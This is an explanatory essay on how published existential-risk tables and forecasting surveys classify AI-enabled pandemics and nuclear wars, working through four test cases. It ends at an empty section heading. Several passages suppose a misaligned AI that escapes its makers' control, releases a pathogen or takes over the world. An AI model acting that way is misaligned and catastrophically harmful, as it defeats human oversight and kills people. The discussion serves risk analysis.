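# How published existential risk tables and forecasting tournaments classify AI-enabled pandemics and wars

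## Why an AI-enabled pandemic or war is hard to classify

Existential risk research is the study of events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Since at least 2008, researchers have published lists of such events with a probability for each. Artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war are usually listed separately. Readers use these lists to compare dangers, and sometimes to work out how much of the total risk comes from AI.

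Suppose a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, escapes their control, then designs and releases a pathogen that kills most of humanity. An AI safety researcher would call this an AI catastrophe, and a fairly standard one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two feared paths, people weaponising AI and people losing control of it, and biological weapons appear on both. A disease researcher would call the same event an engineered pandemic, because the victims died of a pathogen that was deliberately built. Both descriptions are correct, so a forecaster given a list with separate lines for AI and engineered pandemics could count the event under either or both. Unless the list's wording makes clear where the event belongs, readers of the finished numbers cannot tell how it was counted.

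Three sets of estimates show how much depends on that wording. The philosopher Toby Ord published a table of existential risks for the coming century in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The numbers are his subjective judgements, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that Ord meant them to show only "the right order of magnitude".

In an informal survey at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answer for each disaster.

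The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Over four stages, participants made individual forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The institute published separate medians for the experts' and superforecasters' final forecasts.

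### Sorting by what starts the harm, or by what kills

A table can sort risks by who or what starts the harm (an AI system, a state, a terrorist group or nature) or by what kills people (a pathogen, a nuclear weapon or a famine). Either kind of list can work by itself, but when a table mixes them, one event can belong under two entries. In the same way, a death caused by a drunk lorry driver would fit two lines in a table of road deaths that listed drunk drivers, lorries and motorcycles.

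Sandberg and Bostrom put "superintelligent AI", an agent that might do harm in many ways, in the same column as engineered pandemics and nuclear wars, which are ways of dying. Ord's classification also mixes agents with ways of dying. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarises it as natural risks, nuclear weapons, biological risks, environmental risks, unaligned AI and unknown future risks. Unaligned AI is the only entry that names an agent. The one-sentence statement on extinction that many leading technologists signed in 2023 likewise puts AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

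Carelessness alone doesn't explain the overlap between categories, which also appears in ÓhÉigeartaigh's peer-reviewed survey of the literature, despite its separate headings for biological agents, nuclear war and AI. Under the AI heading, ÓhÉigeartaigh describes AI contributing to military escalation and advancing fields such as bioscience faster than people can understand or govern them. Harm of that sort would take the form of a war or a pandemic. The AI heading also covers loss of control over a highly capable system, which ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the scenario most directly linked to extinction. The example given is a system that alters the earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to human survival. That example involves no pathogen or warhead, so it fits only under AI. But a system out of human control could also use a pathogen or a warhead, and then the headings would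 overlap again.

Other work counts some pandemic and nuclear risks as AI risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse risk from the most advanced AI, gives four examples of catastrophic AI risk: the autonomous design and release of new pathogens, the unauthorised control of nuclear arsenals, transport failures and power grid failures. A forecaster who classifies risks this way will give AI a higher estimate than one who counts under AI only the risks left over from other categories.

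### Four test cases

An AI-enabled event is a pandemic or war that would not have happened, or would have been far less likely, without AI. The four cases below all fit that definition but differ in how directly AI is involved in the killing.

| Case | Event | What starts the harm | What kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A misaligned AI releases a pathogen | The AI system | A pathogen |
| B | A terrorist group makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help | The terrorist group | A pathogen |
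| C | A faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | A machine's error, and the officials who believe it | Nuclear weapons |
| D | States go to nuclear war over who will lead in AI, and no AI system takes part in the launch | The states | Nuclear weapons |

In Case A, the event described at the start, AI intends the pandemic, designs the pathogen and releases it. The only argument against counting this as AI risk is that it also fits the pandemic category.

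In case B the chatbot does what its user wants, so nothing in the event is misaligned. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) still treats bioterrorism as a catastrophic AI risk, because AI could reduce the expertise an attacker needs and make the pathogen more lethal or easier to transmit. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes much the same mechanism, and could be describing the same attack, but lists it under biological agents. In that account, advances in biology reduce the cost, expertise and equipment needed for catastrophic weapons, which brings them within reach of small groups.

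Classifying Case B also depends on how much the chatbot helped. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out nerve agent attacks in the 1990s without a chatbot. If a similar group used one today, its attack would be AI-enabled in the sense above only if the group would have failed otherwise, and not if the chatbot just saved it some weeks. Well-informed people could easily disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot.

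The risk in case C grows as states automate warfare. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race for AI leadership would speed up this automation and leave less time for decisions in a crisis, which could lead states to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. Several governments have given assurances that seem to rule this out, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would hold to such a commitment, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch. Case C can also occur without full delegation if officials rely too heavily on a machine's judgement during a crisis, which Rendall and colleagues also warn about.

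False alarms can also happen without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute separates the accidental detonation of a weapon from a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm, and gives the 1983 Petrov incident as an example of a false alarm. A Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong. Attributing a future nuclear exchange of this kind to AI means assuming that the older equipment, or the person AI replaced, would probably have recognized the alarm as false. AI might also prevent some wars. Rendall and colleagues grant that delegating decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational, but lists of risks do not count the exchanges that a better warning system prevented.

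In case D, the states are fighting over AI. Rendall and colleagues write that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead, and each may go to war expecting to win. A state may also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would make its nuclear deterrent useless. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon for the opposing view, that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack, so the war in case D could start over an AI system that does not work or has not been built yet.

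Rendall and colleagues distinguish this danger from loss of control over AI and group it with those "familiar from past arms races". Ord calls this kind of contribution a risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other sources without being listed as a separate risk. The usual example is a war between great powers, which may not itself destroy humanity's future but could push the countries involved towards weapons that would. Rivalry over AI would be a cause of the war, and so one step further removed from the catastrophe.

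A classification can avoid mixing who starts an event with which weapon is used. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) ignores the weapon and sorts events in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill. If nobody did, the event is unintentional. Otherwise, it is classified as intentional killing by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself, and if several of these categories fit, the first in that order applies. In one scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens from drones, which counts as intentional killing by an institution.

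The four cases have fairly clear places in this scheme, provided they kill nearly everyone. The misaligned AI's pathogen goes under AI, the terrorists' pathogen under individuals, and the war over AI leadership under states. The false alarm probably goes under states too. Officials who launch on a false warning intend to kill people in the enemy country, and Critch and Tsimerman treat an intention to kill some people as the intention behind the whole event. Each event falls into only one category, and because AI comes last in the order, the AI category includes only intentional killings that no human also wanted. If a terrorist group deliberately released an AI that was bent on killing, the event would go under the group. The scheme also has no categories for pathogens or warheads as such, so readers of the published lists can't use it to compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, which is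 the comparison they want.

### Double counting, unassigned events and AI's share

Double counting happens when a list includes the probability of the same possible event in two lines, which makes their total too high. For example, a hypothetical list might give AI 3% and engineered pandemics 3%, with case A accounting for one percentage point of each and no other overlap. The lines would add up to 6%, but the chance of at least one of these events would be 5%.

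The overlap also makes it harder to compare one line with another. Axios quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison is clear if AI plays no part in the nuclear wars. If AI sets off some of them, as in case C, those wars belong to both of the categories being compared.

An unassigned event is a possible event that no line's wording covers. For example, an ordinary control program might malfunction and bring down power grids across several continents. Sandberg and Bostrom's list has no line for this, since it involves no superintelligence, war or pathogen. The gap is not a mistake, because they did not intend the list to include all the biggest risks, but it means the lines may add up to less than the total risk. A list can contain both double counting and unassigned events, and their effects on the total may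 not cancel out.

AI's share is the probability assigned to AI divided by a total. The total may be a figure the forecasters stated separately, such as the overall risk of extinction in the Oxford survey, or the sum of the lines. In the invented list above, AI's share is 60% using the true total but only 50% using the sum.

Removing either the terrorists or the chatbot would prevent the attack in case B. Someone who wants to know how much risk would disappear if AI were safe should therefore count the whole attack under AI, and someone who asks the same about terrorism should count it all under terrorism. Both are right, but their answers can add up to more than 100% and do not belong in one column. The tournament's organisers tried to settle such cases with a but-for test, under which a thing caused an event if, without it, the event would not have happened or would have been extremely unlikely.

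### Three outcomes that are not the same

The published figures also differ in how bad an event has to be before it counts. Three definitions matter most:

- An existential catastrophe, in Ord's definition, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, by a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or by a dystopia from which it never escapes.
- Extinction, in the tournament, means human extinction or a fall of the world population below 5,000.
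- A catastrophe, in the tournament, is the death of more than 10% of living humans within a five-year period.

Any event that meets the tournament's definition of extinction also meets its definition of catastrophe. Fewer than sixteen five-year periods fit between 2022 and 2100, and a population of eight billion that lost a tenth of its members in each of them would still number about 1.5 billion. A fall below 5,000 people by 2100 would therefore require a loss of more than a tenth within at least one five-year period, which counts as a catastrophe, so a forecaster's probability of catastrophe should never be lower than their probability of extinction.

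Ord's existential catastrophe only partly overlaps with the tournament's categories of catastrophe and extinction. An AI that took permanent control of the world without killing anyone could be an existential catastrophe but would fit neither of the tournament's categories. A plague that left 4,000 survivors whose descendants rebuilt civilisation would count as extinction in the tournament but would not be an existential catastrophe. The word "doom" is used just as loosely in public debate. Axios reports that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

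No fixed factor converts an estimate of catastrophe risk into an estimate of extinction risk, because the gap between them depends on the hazard. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, though other modellers expect a milder effect on the climate, and judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Cases C and D could therefore account for much of the risk of catastrophe but very little of the risk of extinction. A misaligned AI might hunt for survivors, which a nuclear winter cannot do, so the probability of case A probably falls by a smaller proportion when the threshold rises from catastrophe to extinction. AI's share of the risk can therefore differ between the two outcomes even if the same forecasters estimate both and hold the same views about AI throughout.

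## One author's judgement: the table in The Precipice

Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* (2020) gives Ord's best guess at the chance that each source of risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, or by about 2120.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
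| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

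Anthropogenic risks are risks from human activity. Most of these numbers also appear in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview in which Robert Wiblin read them out to Ord. The others (other environmental damage and the two broad anthropogenic lines) appear in Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), a commentary on the table. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) gives Ord's total for all natural causes as 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that must come from supervolcanoes. The total leaves out naturally arising pandemics. Aird notes that Ord puts them among the future risks, partly because air travel and other social changes have altered how diseases arise and spread.

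The table estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) uses the wrong term in its title, although the article correctly gives 1 in 6 as the chance of "existential catastrophe". The difference matters most for AI. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk, because even an AI that went badly wrong might not want to kill everyone. Humanity would still have lost control of its future, which counts as an existential catastrophe.

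Ord also dates a catastrophe from the point of no return rather than from the deaths. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when anyone could have launched a deflection mission or stockpiled enough food. This matters for case A, where the AI escapes human control some time before anyone falls ill.

Ord's caption warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%. Aird thought even this sounded too precise, and suspected that for some risks even the order of magnitude is uncertain. A reader of Aird's post suggested that the factor of 3 came from rounding to the nearest power of ten, which changes a number by a factor of about 3.2 at most. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that he had usually rounded this way.

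Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that a reader who follows the book's evidence may not feel compelled to accept his numbers, and that someone who put AI risk at 2% would not disagree with him by much. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a training programme, is more critical of such estimates. It points out that nobody can check forecasts of unprecedented events decades ahead, and its writers could not agree whether such numbers are better than none.

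In his total of 1 in 6, Ord also assumes that people will act to reduce the risks. If the world kept mostly ignoring them, he would put the total at about 1 in 3. He expects near misses with AI and with engineered pathogens to make people take the risks more seriously, so his estimates for both already allow for some success in making the technologies safer.

### What "unaligned AI" covers

Aird found no exact definition of "unaligned AI" in the book, and listed five dangers that Ord's 1 in 10 might include:

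- AI systems that don't even try to do what their operators want, such as one that seizes power to pursue its own goals
- AI systems that try to do what their operators want but make a catastrophic mistake
- AI systems that do what their operators want, when the operators are malicious or hungry for power
- AI systems that serve the values people think they have, but not the values they really have or ought to have
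- AI systems that are not agents at all, but do harm as a side effect of their work, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy

The four test cases match this list quite well. The misaligned AI in case A pursues its own goals, the chatbot in case B obeys a malicious operator, and the warning system in case C makes a catastrophic mistake. Case D fits less closely, but if a state goes to war because it fears that a rival's AI will find its submarines, the AI's ability to find submarines has been enough to destabilise nuclear strategy. If the 1 in 10 covers everything on Aird's list, all four cases could belong to the AI line, and each would also fit the line for engineered pandemics or nuclear war.

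Aird saw three ways to read the number. It might cover all five dangers, only some because Ord considers the rest negligible, or only some even though the rest are serious, which would leave the rest without an estimate. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four dangers on the list could add substantially to the risk, so on the last reading the full risk from AI could be well above 1 in 10.

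The idea that Ord considers the rest negligible is the easiest to reject. As Aird points out, the table includes stellar explosions at 1 in a billion, and Ord surely thinks AI misuse is more likely than that. The book's section on AI, which *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces, is mostly about "an AI system seizing control of the future", because Ord finds that the most plausible existential risk from AI. But he adds that there are other threats, and that experts disagree about which is the greatest. These include people gradually handing over more and more power to AI systems, and "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems". Since he reports that disagreement, he is unlikely to have assigned zero risk to all but one of the threats.

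It is unclear from the book whether the 1 in 10 includes these other threats. They appear in a section headed "Unaligned artificial intelligence", which suggests that it does. But Ord introduces them as alternatives to the scenario he has described, and a system that faithfully carries out a terrorist's orders is an odd example of unaligned AI. Elsewhere in the section he warns that some developers will care more about "winning wars or maximizing profits" than about human values. This warning is about why someone might build a dangerous system, and it is equally consistent with a later loss of control and with deliberate misuse.

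In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord split his estimate into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity fails to come through the transition in charge of its future. Multiplied together, these give 10%. A faulty warning system or a chatbot that coaches a terrorist doesn't have to be more intelligent than humanity, so the calculation doesn't include harm from systems like these. Ord also said that he would be "a lot less worried" about AI that is nothing like an agent, such as a system that only answers questions.

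The calculation still allows the AI line to include some misuse. If a cult used an obedient superintelligence to wipe out humanity, that would fit both parts as Ord described them, because people would have created something more intelligent than themselves and then lost their potential, even though the AI was following orders. Ord also offered the calculation as a "bird's eye view" of a number he had thought about for a long time, not as a definition. It makes the broadest reading of the AI line hard to defend, but it doesn't show exactly what the line includes.

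### Where AI's other harms could go

Aird's worry was that some dangers from AI might have no estimate. Some of them may have one on another line.

When Wiblin and colleagues asked about engineered pandemics, Ord named three sources. Scientists might make a pathogen deadlier or more infectious to study it, and then let it escape. States might build biological weapons. Terrorist groups or cults might try to kill everyone. Although small groups have far fewer resources than states, Ord guessed that they account for more of the 1 in 30, because biological techniques spread so quickly. He said that with recent breakthroughs such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, students could repeat prize-winning work about a year later. As more people become able to do such work, the chance grows that one of them wants to kill everybody.

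All of these sources are human. They include a terrorist who uses a chatbot, because the chatbot is another way for people to get expertise they lack, but not an AI that engineers a plague for its own purposes.

Ord's estimate for nuclear war also has two parts. He puts the chance of an all-out nuclear war within a hundred years at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at 2%. The 5% includes wars that start for any reason, such as a machine's false alarm. The 2% is low because the scientists who now study nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun, told Ord they could not see how it would kill everyone. He thinks a country like New Zealand might well remain an industrial society. But he leaves some room for effects that nobody has thought of, since nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested nuclear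 winter.

Aird lists the contents of the "Other anthropogenic risks" line as dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and "our most radical scientific experiments". None of these is a pandemic or a nuclear war in the ordinary sense, so none of the four test cases belongs on this line. The line could still include some harm from AI, because a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would be both a dystopian scenario and a deliberate misuse of AI.

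"Unforeseen anthropogenic risks" are those that nobody has yet thought of. Ord based his estimate partly on how poorly people 50 or 100 years ago would have predicted what he now considers the greatest dangers. He almost certainly did not mean the category to include the misuse of AI, because he describes that risk in the same book.

### Great-power war as a risk factor

A great-power war, meaning a war between the world's most powerful countries or blocs, has no line in the table. Ord treats it as a risk factor, which he measures by asking how much lower the total risk would be without it. Health researchers similarly sort illness by disease, such as cancer or heart attacks, and also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

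Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that ruling out great-power war would remove something like a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. The table puts nuclear war at 0.1 percentage points, so even if every war on that line were between great powers, it would account for only about 6% of the reduction. The rest has to come from other lines. Ord's explanation is that a world without such wars, or the threat of them, would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. His book also describes how rivalry between states could raise the risk from AI without any fighting, because a state that develops AI slowly and safely may fear that another will get there first.

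Contributions from risk factors don't have to add up to the total risk, because they overlap. Suppose that one percentage point of risk comes from catastrophes that need both a great-power war and mass unemployment. Preventing either would remove that point, and preventing both would still remove only one point. Ord says more generally that once one factor is gone, removing another may reduce risk by less than its estimated contribution.

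In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord named mass unemployment caused by AI as another possible risk factor. If machines replaced most human labour, he argued, the resulting tensions could bring extreme policies and new ideologies, and leave humanity less able to deal with existential risks. No line in the table would record this harm as AI, though it might raise the estimates in several of them.

Ord considers the effect of a risk factor directly comparable with the size of a risk, so in principle someone could also ask how much existential risk would vanish if AI did not exist. That question is broader than the one Ord answers with the 1 in 10 in his table. The answer would include the chatbot in case B and the warning system in case C, to the extent that AI made the difference. It could still be lower than 10%, because Ord thinks AI might help protect humanity from other dangers, and that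 protection would vanish too.

### Overlap between the lines

*The Precipice* also discusses how separate risks combine into a total. *A critique of The Precipice* praises the mathematics and highlights Ord's point about correlation, the tendency of two risks to occur in the same possible futures. The more closely risks are correlated, the more of the total comes from the largest one.

Ord's two largest named risks show how this works. The chance of at least one of two catastrophes is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance of both:

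P(AI or pandemic) = P(AI) + P(pandemic) − P(both)

If unaligned AI and an engineered pandemic could never both destroy humanity's potential in the same future, the combined risk would be 10% plus 3.3%, or 13.3%. If the two were independent, it would be 13%. If an engineered pandemic destroyed humanity's potential only in futures where unaligned AI also did, the combined risk would be 10%, and eliminating engineered pandemics would not lower it.

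The same formula would correct for double counting, because an event that belongs to both lines is part of "both". But someone first has to decide which events those are. Correlation depends on facts about the world, such as whether a century careless enough to lose control of AI would also be careless with pathogens, but whether case A belongs on one line or two depends on what the labels mean. Neither the formula nor the stated total can settle that. The lines add up to about 19%, and the stated total is 16.7%, or 1 in 6, but independent risks of this size would combine to about 18%, which already rounds to 1 in 6.

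### Ord's update of 2024

Ord gave no new numbers in *The Precipice Revisited*, saying that his old ones were heavily rounded and that none of the risks had moved far enough to change them. He wrote that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed.

The talk comes closest to settling case B. Under pandemics, before turning to "AI risk" as a separate subject, Ord discusses language models that could teach people to make and release new pathogens. He says this "isn't a qualitative change in the risk of engineered pandemics", because biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. He says language models extend and speed up that spread, and he expects them to increase the risk from bioterrorism unless developers remove these abilities from future systems. Also under pandemics,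 he mentions AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that increased the number of known protein structures from about 50 thousand to 200 million. He says it has no direct effect on existential risk, but that faster progress in biology could bring new dangers sooner and leave less time to anticipate them.

This is good evidence that when AI helps a person make a pathogen, Ord thinks of it as an increase in pandemic risk. But he was organising a talk, not defining the rows of a table, and he never says that the 1 in 10 estimate excludes such attacks.

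Ord confirms that the book's treatment of AI concentrated on agents that outmanoeuvre humanity. He says this scenario "doesn't directly apply" to language models, which are not inherently agents, though he expected that people would be able to build agents from them, as they since have. He also worries that a race between the largest technology companies could push laboratories to release systems too early. He thinks nuclear risk has risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a likely new arms race and a collapse in funding for arms control work. He does not include AI among these reasons, so the talk adds nothing on false alarms or on wars over AI.

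### The four cases in Ord's table

The table below labels a placement "stated" if Ord says it outright, "implied" if it follows from how he described or calculated a line in his own table, and "undetermined" if his remarks support different placements.

| Case | Unaligned AI line | Pandemic or nuclear line |
|---|---|---|
| A: a misaligned AI releases a pathogen | Yes (implied) | Engineered pandemics: no (implied) |
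| B: terrorists make a pathogen with a chatbot's help | Undetermined | Engineered pandemics: yes (implied) |
| C: a faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | No (implied) | Nuclear war: yes (implied) |
| D: states go to nuclear war over AI leadership | No (implied) | Nuclear war: yes (implied); great-power war is a risk factor (stated) |

Case A is the clearest. The book's section on AI includes "having the humans under its control use weapons of mass destruction" among the ways an AI might take over, so Ord evidently regards a massacre of this kind as a step in an AI takeover, whatever the weapon. His way of dating catastrophes also puts the event under AI, since humanity's last chance to save itself may have passed when the AI escaped, before it released anything. The case for keeping the event off the pandemic line is weaker, because it rests only on Ord having named human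 sources when he explained what he meant by engineered pandemics. Another forecaster who saw only the two labels could reasonably count the event under both.

Case B clearly belongs under engineered pandemics. Whether it also belongs under AI depends on how capable the AI is. Ord's two-part calculation suggests that it does not if the AI is a chatbot of ordinary ability. It might if the AI is one of the "extremely powerful" systems in his sentence about misuse, but he gives no threshold separating those systems from ordinary ones.

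The warning system in case C is one of many things that could start the war Ord gives a 5% chance, and it could fail without any superhuman intelligence being involved. Aird was right that the book alone doesn't exclude such events from the AI line, but given the interview, it is hard to see how they could have contributed to the 1 in 10. The same goes for the war in case D, where the AI that the states are fighting over may not exist yet. Besides the nuclear line, that war could add to the estimate for engineered pandemics if the states turned to biological weapons, or to the estimate for unaligned AI if they gave up on AI safety in order to win.

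The nuclear cases hardly affect the size of Ord's AI estimate. Counting all of his nuclear war risk as AI risk would raise the estimate from 10% to 10.1%, a change well within his rounding. His estimate for engineered pandemics is a third as large as the one for AI, so case B could make a visible difference, depending on how many of those pandemics would need an AI's help.

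## A one-off survey: the Oxford conference of 2008

The Oxford survey's figures are medians of answers from people whom the published report doesn't name, so nobody can ask the respondents what they meant, as Wiblin could ask Ord about his numbers. Readers have to work out what each line covers from its wording, with some help from what the participants heard at the conference that week.

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed, held the conference from 17 to 20 July 2008. Survey respondents estimated the chance that each kind of disaster would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction. They also estimated the overall risk of extinction.

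In their five-page report, Sandberg and Bostrom do not define the risks, give a rule for deciding what caused a death, or state how many people answered, though an appendix plots each answer as a grey dot. According to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, a magazine article from the conference, the opening lectures drew a "small" audience, so the medians may be based on few answers.

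Few of the speakers worked on AI. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) include talks on comets, exploding stars, insurance, the influenza of 1918 and nuclear terrorism, but only one specifically about AI, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The conference's programme (2008) lists that talk on the last morning. Nobody recorded when participants filled in the form, so some may have answered the AI question before hearing the talk. Ord gave a joint talk that day with Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand, so the survey and the table in *The Precipice* came from the same small field.

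The table gives the medians under the survey's own labels. The last column divides the extinction figure by the figure for a billion dead.

| Risk | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number killed by molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Total killed by superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
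| Total killed in all wars (including civil wars) | 98% | 30% | 4% | 13% |
| Number killed in the single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Total killed in all nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Number killed in the single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Number killed in the single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1% |
| Total killed in all acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 3% |
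| Overall risk of extinction before 2100 | n/a | n/a | 19% | n/a |

Molecular nanotechnology here means a hypothetical way of building products, including weapons, atom by atom. The 2100 deadline almost certainly applies to every row of the original table, although only the last row mentions it. Aird (2020), in a database of existential risk estimates, notes that a later literature review gave no time frame for the individual rows, and thinks this was a mistake. The opening sentence of the survey report supports Aird's view, because it refers to disasters "of different types before 2100".

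### Where the lines overlap

The figures for all wars and for nuclear war certainly overlap, because deaths in a nuclear war count towards both. The eight extinction figures add up to about 17.6%, but that sum includes nuclear war twice. Without the separate nuclear war figure, the total is about 16.6%.

There is probably more double counting in the war line. Its median for extinction is 4%, against 1% for nuclear wars. Comparing medians is only a rough guide, but participants seem to have thought most of the extinction risk from war came from something other than nuclear weapons. The obvious candidates are nanotech weapons and engineered pathogens, which both have their own lines. Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, who gave the conference's talk on molecular manufacturing, listed an arms race "leading to global war" and "radically enhanced intelligences" among the technology's dangers. A war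 fought with nanotech weapons or engineered pathogens would fit two lines, and if a superintelligence used the weapons, the event would also fit the AI line.

As in Ord's table, only the AI line names an agent. "Killed by superintelligent AI" covers any method the AI might choose, and "the single biggest engineered pandemic" covers any engineered pathogen, whoever or whatever built it. Case A, in which a misaligned AI releases a pathogen, therefore fits both lines if the AI is superintelligent. Ord gave some reason to keep this event off his pandemic line, because he named only human sources when he discussed engineered pandemics. The survey includes no similar wording, and we can't tell from the medians where participants put case A.

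Case B belongs only under engineered pandemics, because a chatbot that helps terrorists make a pathogen isn't "superintelligent", as the AI line requires. Participants had also heard about such attackers in Ali Nouri's lecture on biosecurity. If the terrorists had an obedient superintelligence, the event could also fit the AI line, since the label isn't limited to AI that acts for itself. The survey has separate lines for nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, but it makes no similar distinction for AI.

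The faulty warning system in case C isn't superintelligent either. It could start a nuclear war, which would count under both nuclear wars and all wars. The participants probably counted accidental nuclear exchanges as wars. Joseph Cirincione's lecture on nuclear war described how Russian officers in 1995 mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack and recommended a launch. When the survey asked for advice to policymakers, some participants suggested making arsenals harder to launch by accident. Case D, a nuclear war over leadership in AI, also fits the two war lines but not the AI line.

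| Case | Superintelligent AI | Engineered pandemic | All wars | Nuclear wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a misaligned AI releases a pathogen | Yes, if superintelligent | Yes | No | No |
| B: terrorists make a pathogen with a chatbot's help | No | Yes | No | No |
| C: a faulty AI warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| D: states go to nuclear war over AI leadership | No | No | Yes | Yes |

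These placements follow the form's wording, but participants did not always do so. The form invited them to add risks, and one suggestion was a high-tech war against societies that depend on fragile computer systems, which the line for all wars already covered. Whoever suggested it either overlooked that line or had a narrower idea of war.

The lines also measure different things. Some cover the total killed by every event of a kind up to 2100, and others cover only the number killed in the single biggest event. Ten wars that each killed 200,000 people would pass the threshold of a million dead, but ten engineered pandemics of the same size would not. This makes wars look more dangerous than pandemics at the lower thresholds and helps explain why the war line starts at 98%. The difference hardly matters for extinction, because one event would probably cause most of the deaths.

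### Why the AI figure does not fall

The survey's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, the same as its estimate of the chance that AI kills at least a billion people. For every other risk listed, the estimate for extinction is at most half the estimate for at least a billion deaths, and for nuclear wars it is one tenth.

Taken as one person's estimates, the medians for AI imply that a superintelligence might kill between a million and a billion people, or might kill everyone, but would not kill billions and leave survivors. A very large war would have roughly that last outcome. The figures therefore look more like the view of someone picturing a takeover, in which an AI has no reason to stop, than of someone picturing a war that AI helped to start.

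The conference talks fit this reading. Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the magazine's closing dispatch, says that the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism considered neither an extinction risk, and treats AI and nanotechnology as the risks that could end the species. In its account of Yudkowsky's talk, an unfriendly AI kills off humanity, with "no final battle" and nowhere to hide. But the participants didn't just repeat the speakers' views, since they gave nuclear wars a 1% chance of causing extinction.

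But we can't tell from the medians what anyone pictured. Suppose five people put the chance of AI killing a billion people at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and the chance of it causing extinction, in the same order, at 0%, 0.1%, 5%, 6% and 10%. Both medians are 5%, yet four of the five thought that an AI which killed a billion people would probably leave survivors. People also tend to answer in round numbers, which makes two medians more likely to match. And since participants could skip questions, the two medians may not come from the same people.

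The wording of the question is another reason for caution. The question was about superintelligent AI, so participants who worried about AI in nuclear command systems had no reason to include that risk on this line. They would have included it in the war lines, where nobody can now separate it from the risk of wars that have nothing to do with AI. The flat AI line is some evidence of how participants imagined a hostile superintelligence, but hardly any evidence of how likely they thought an AI-enabled war was.

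### What could have distorted the answers

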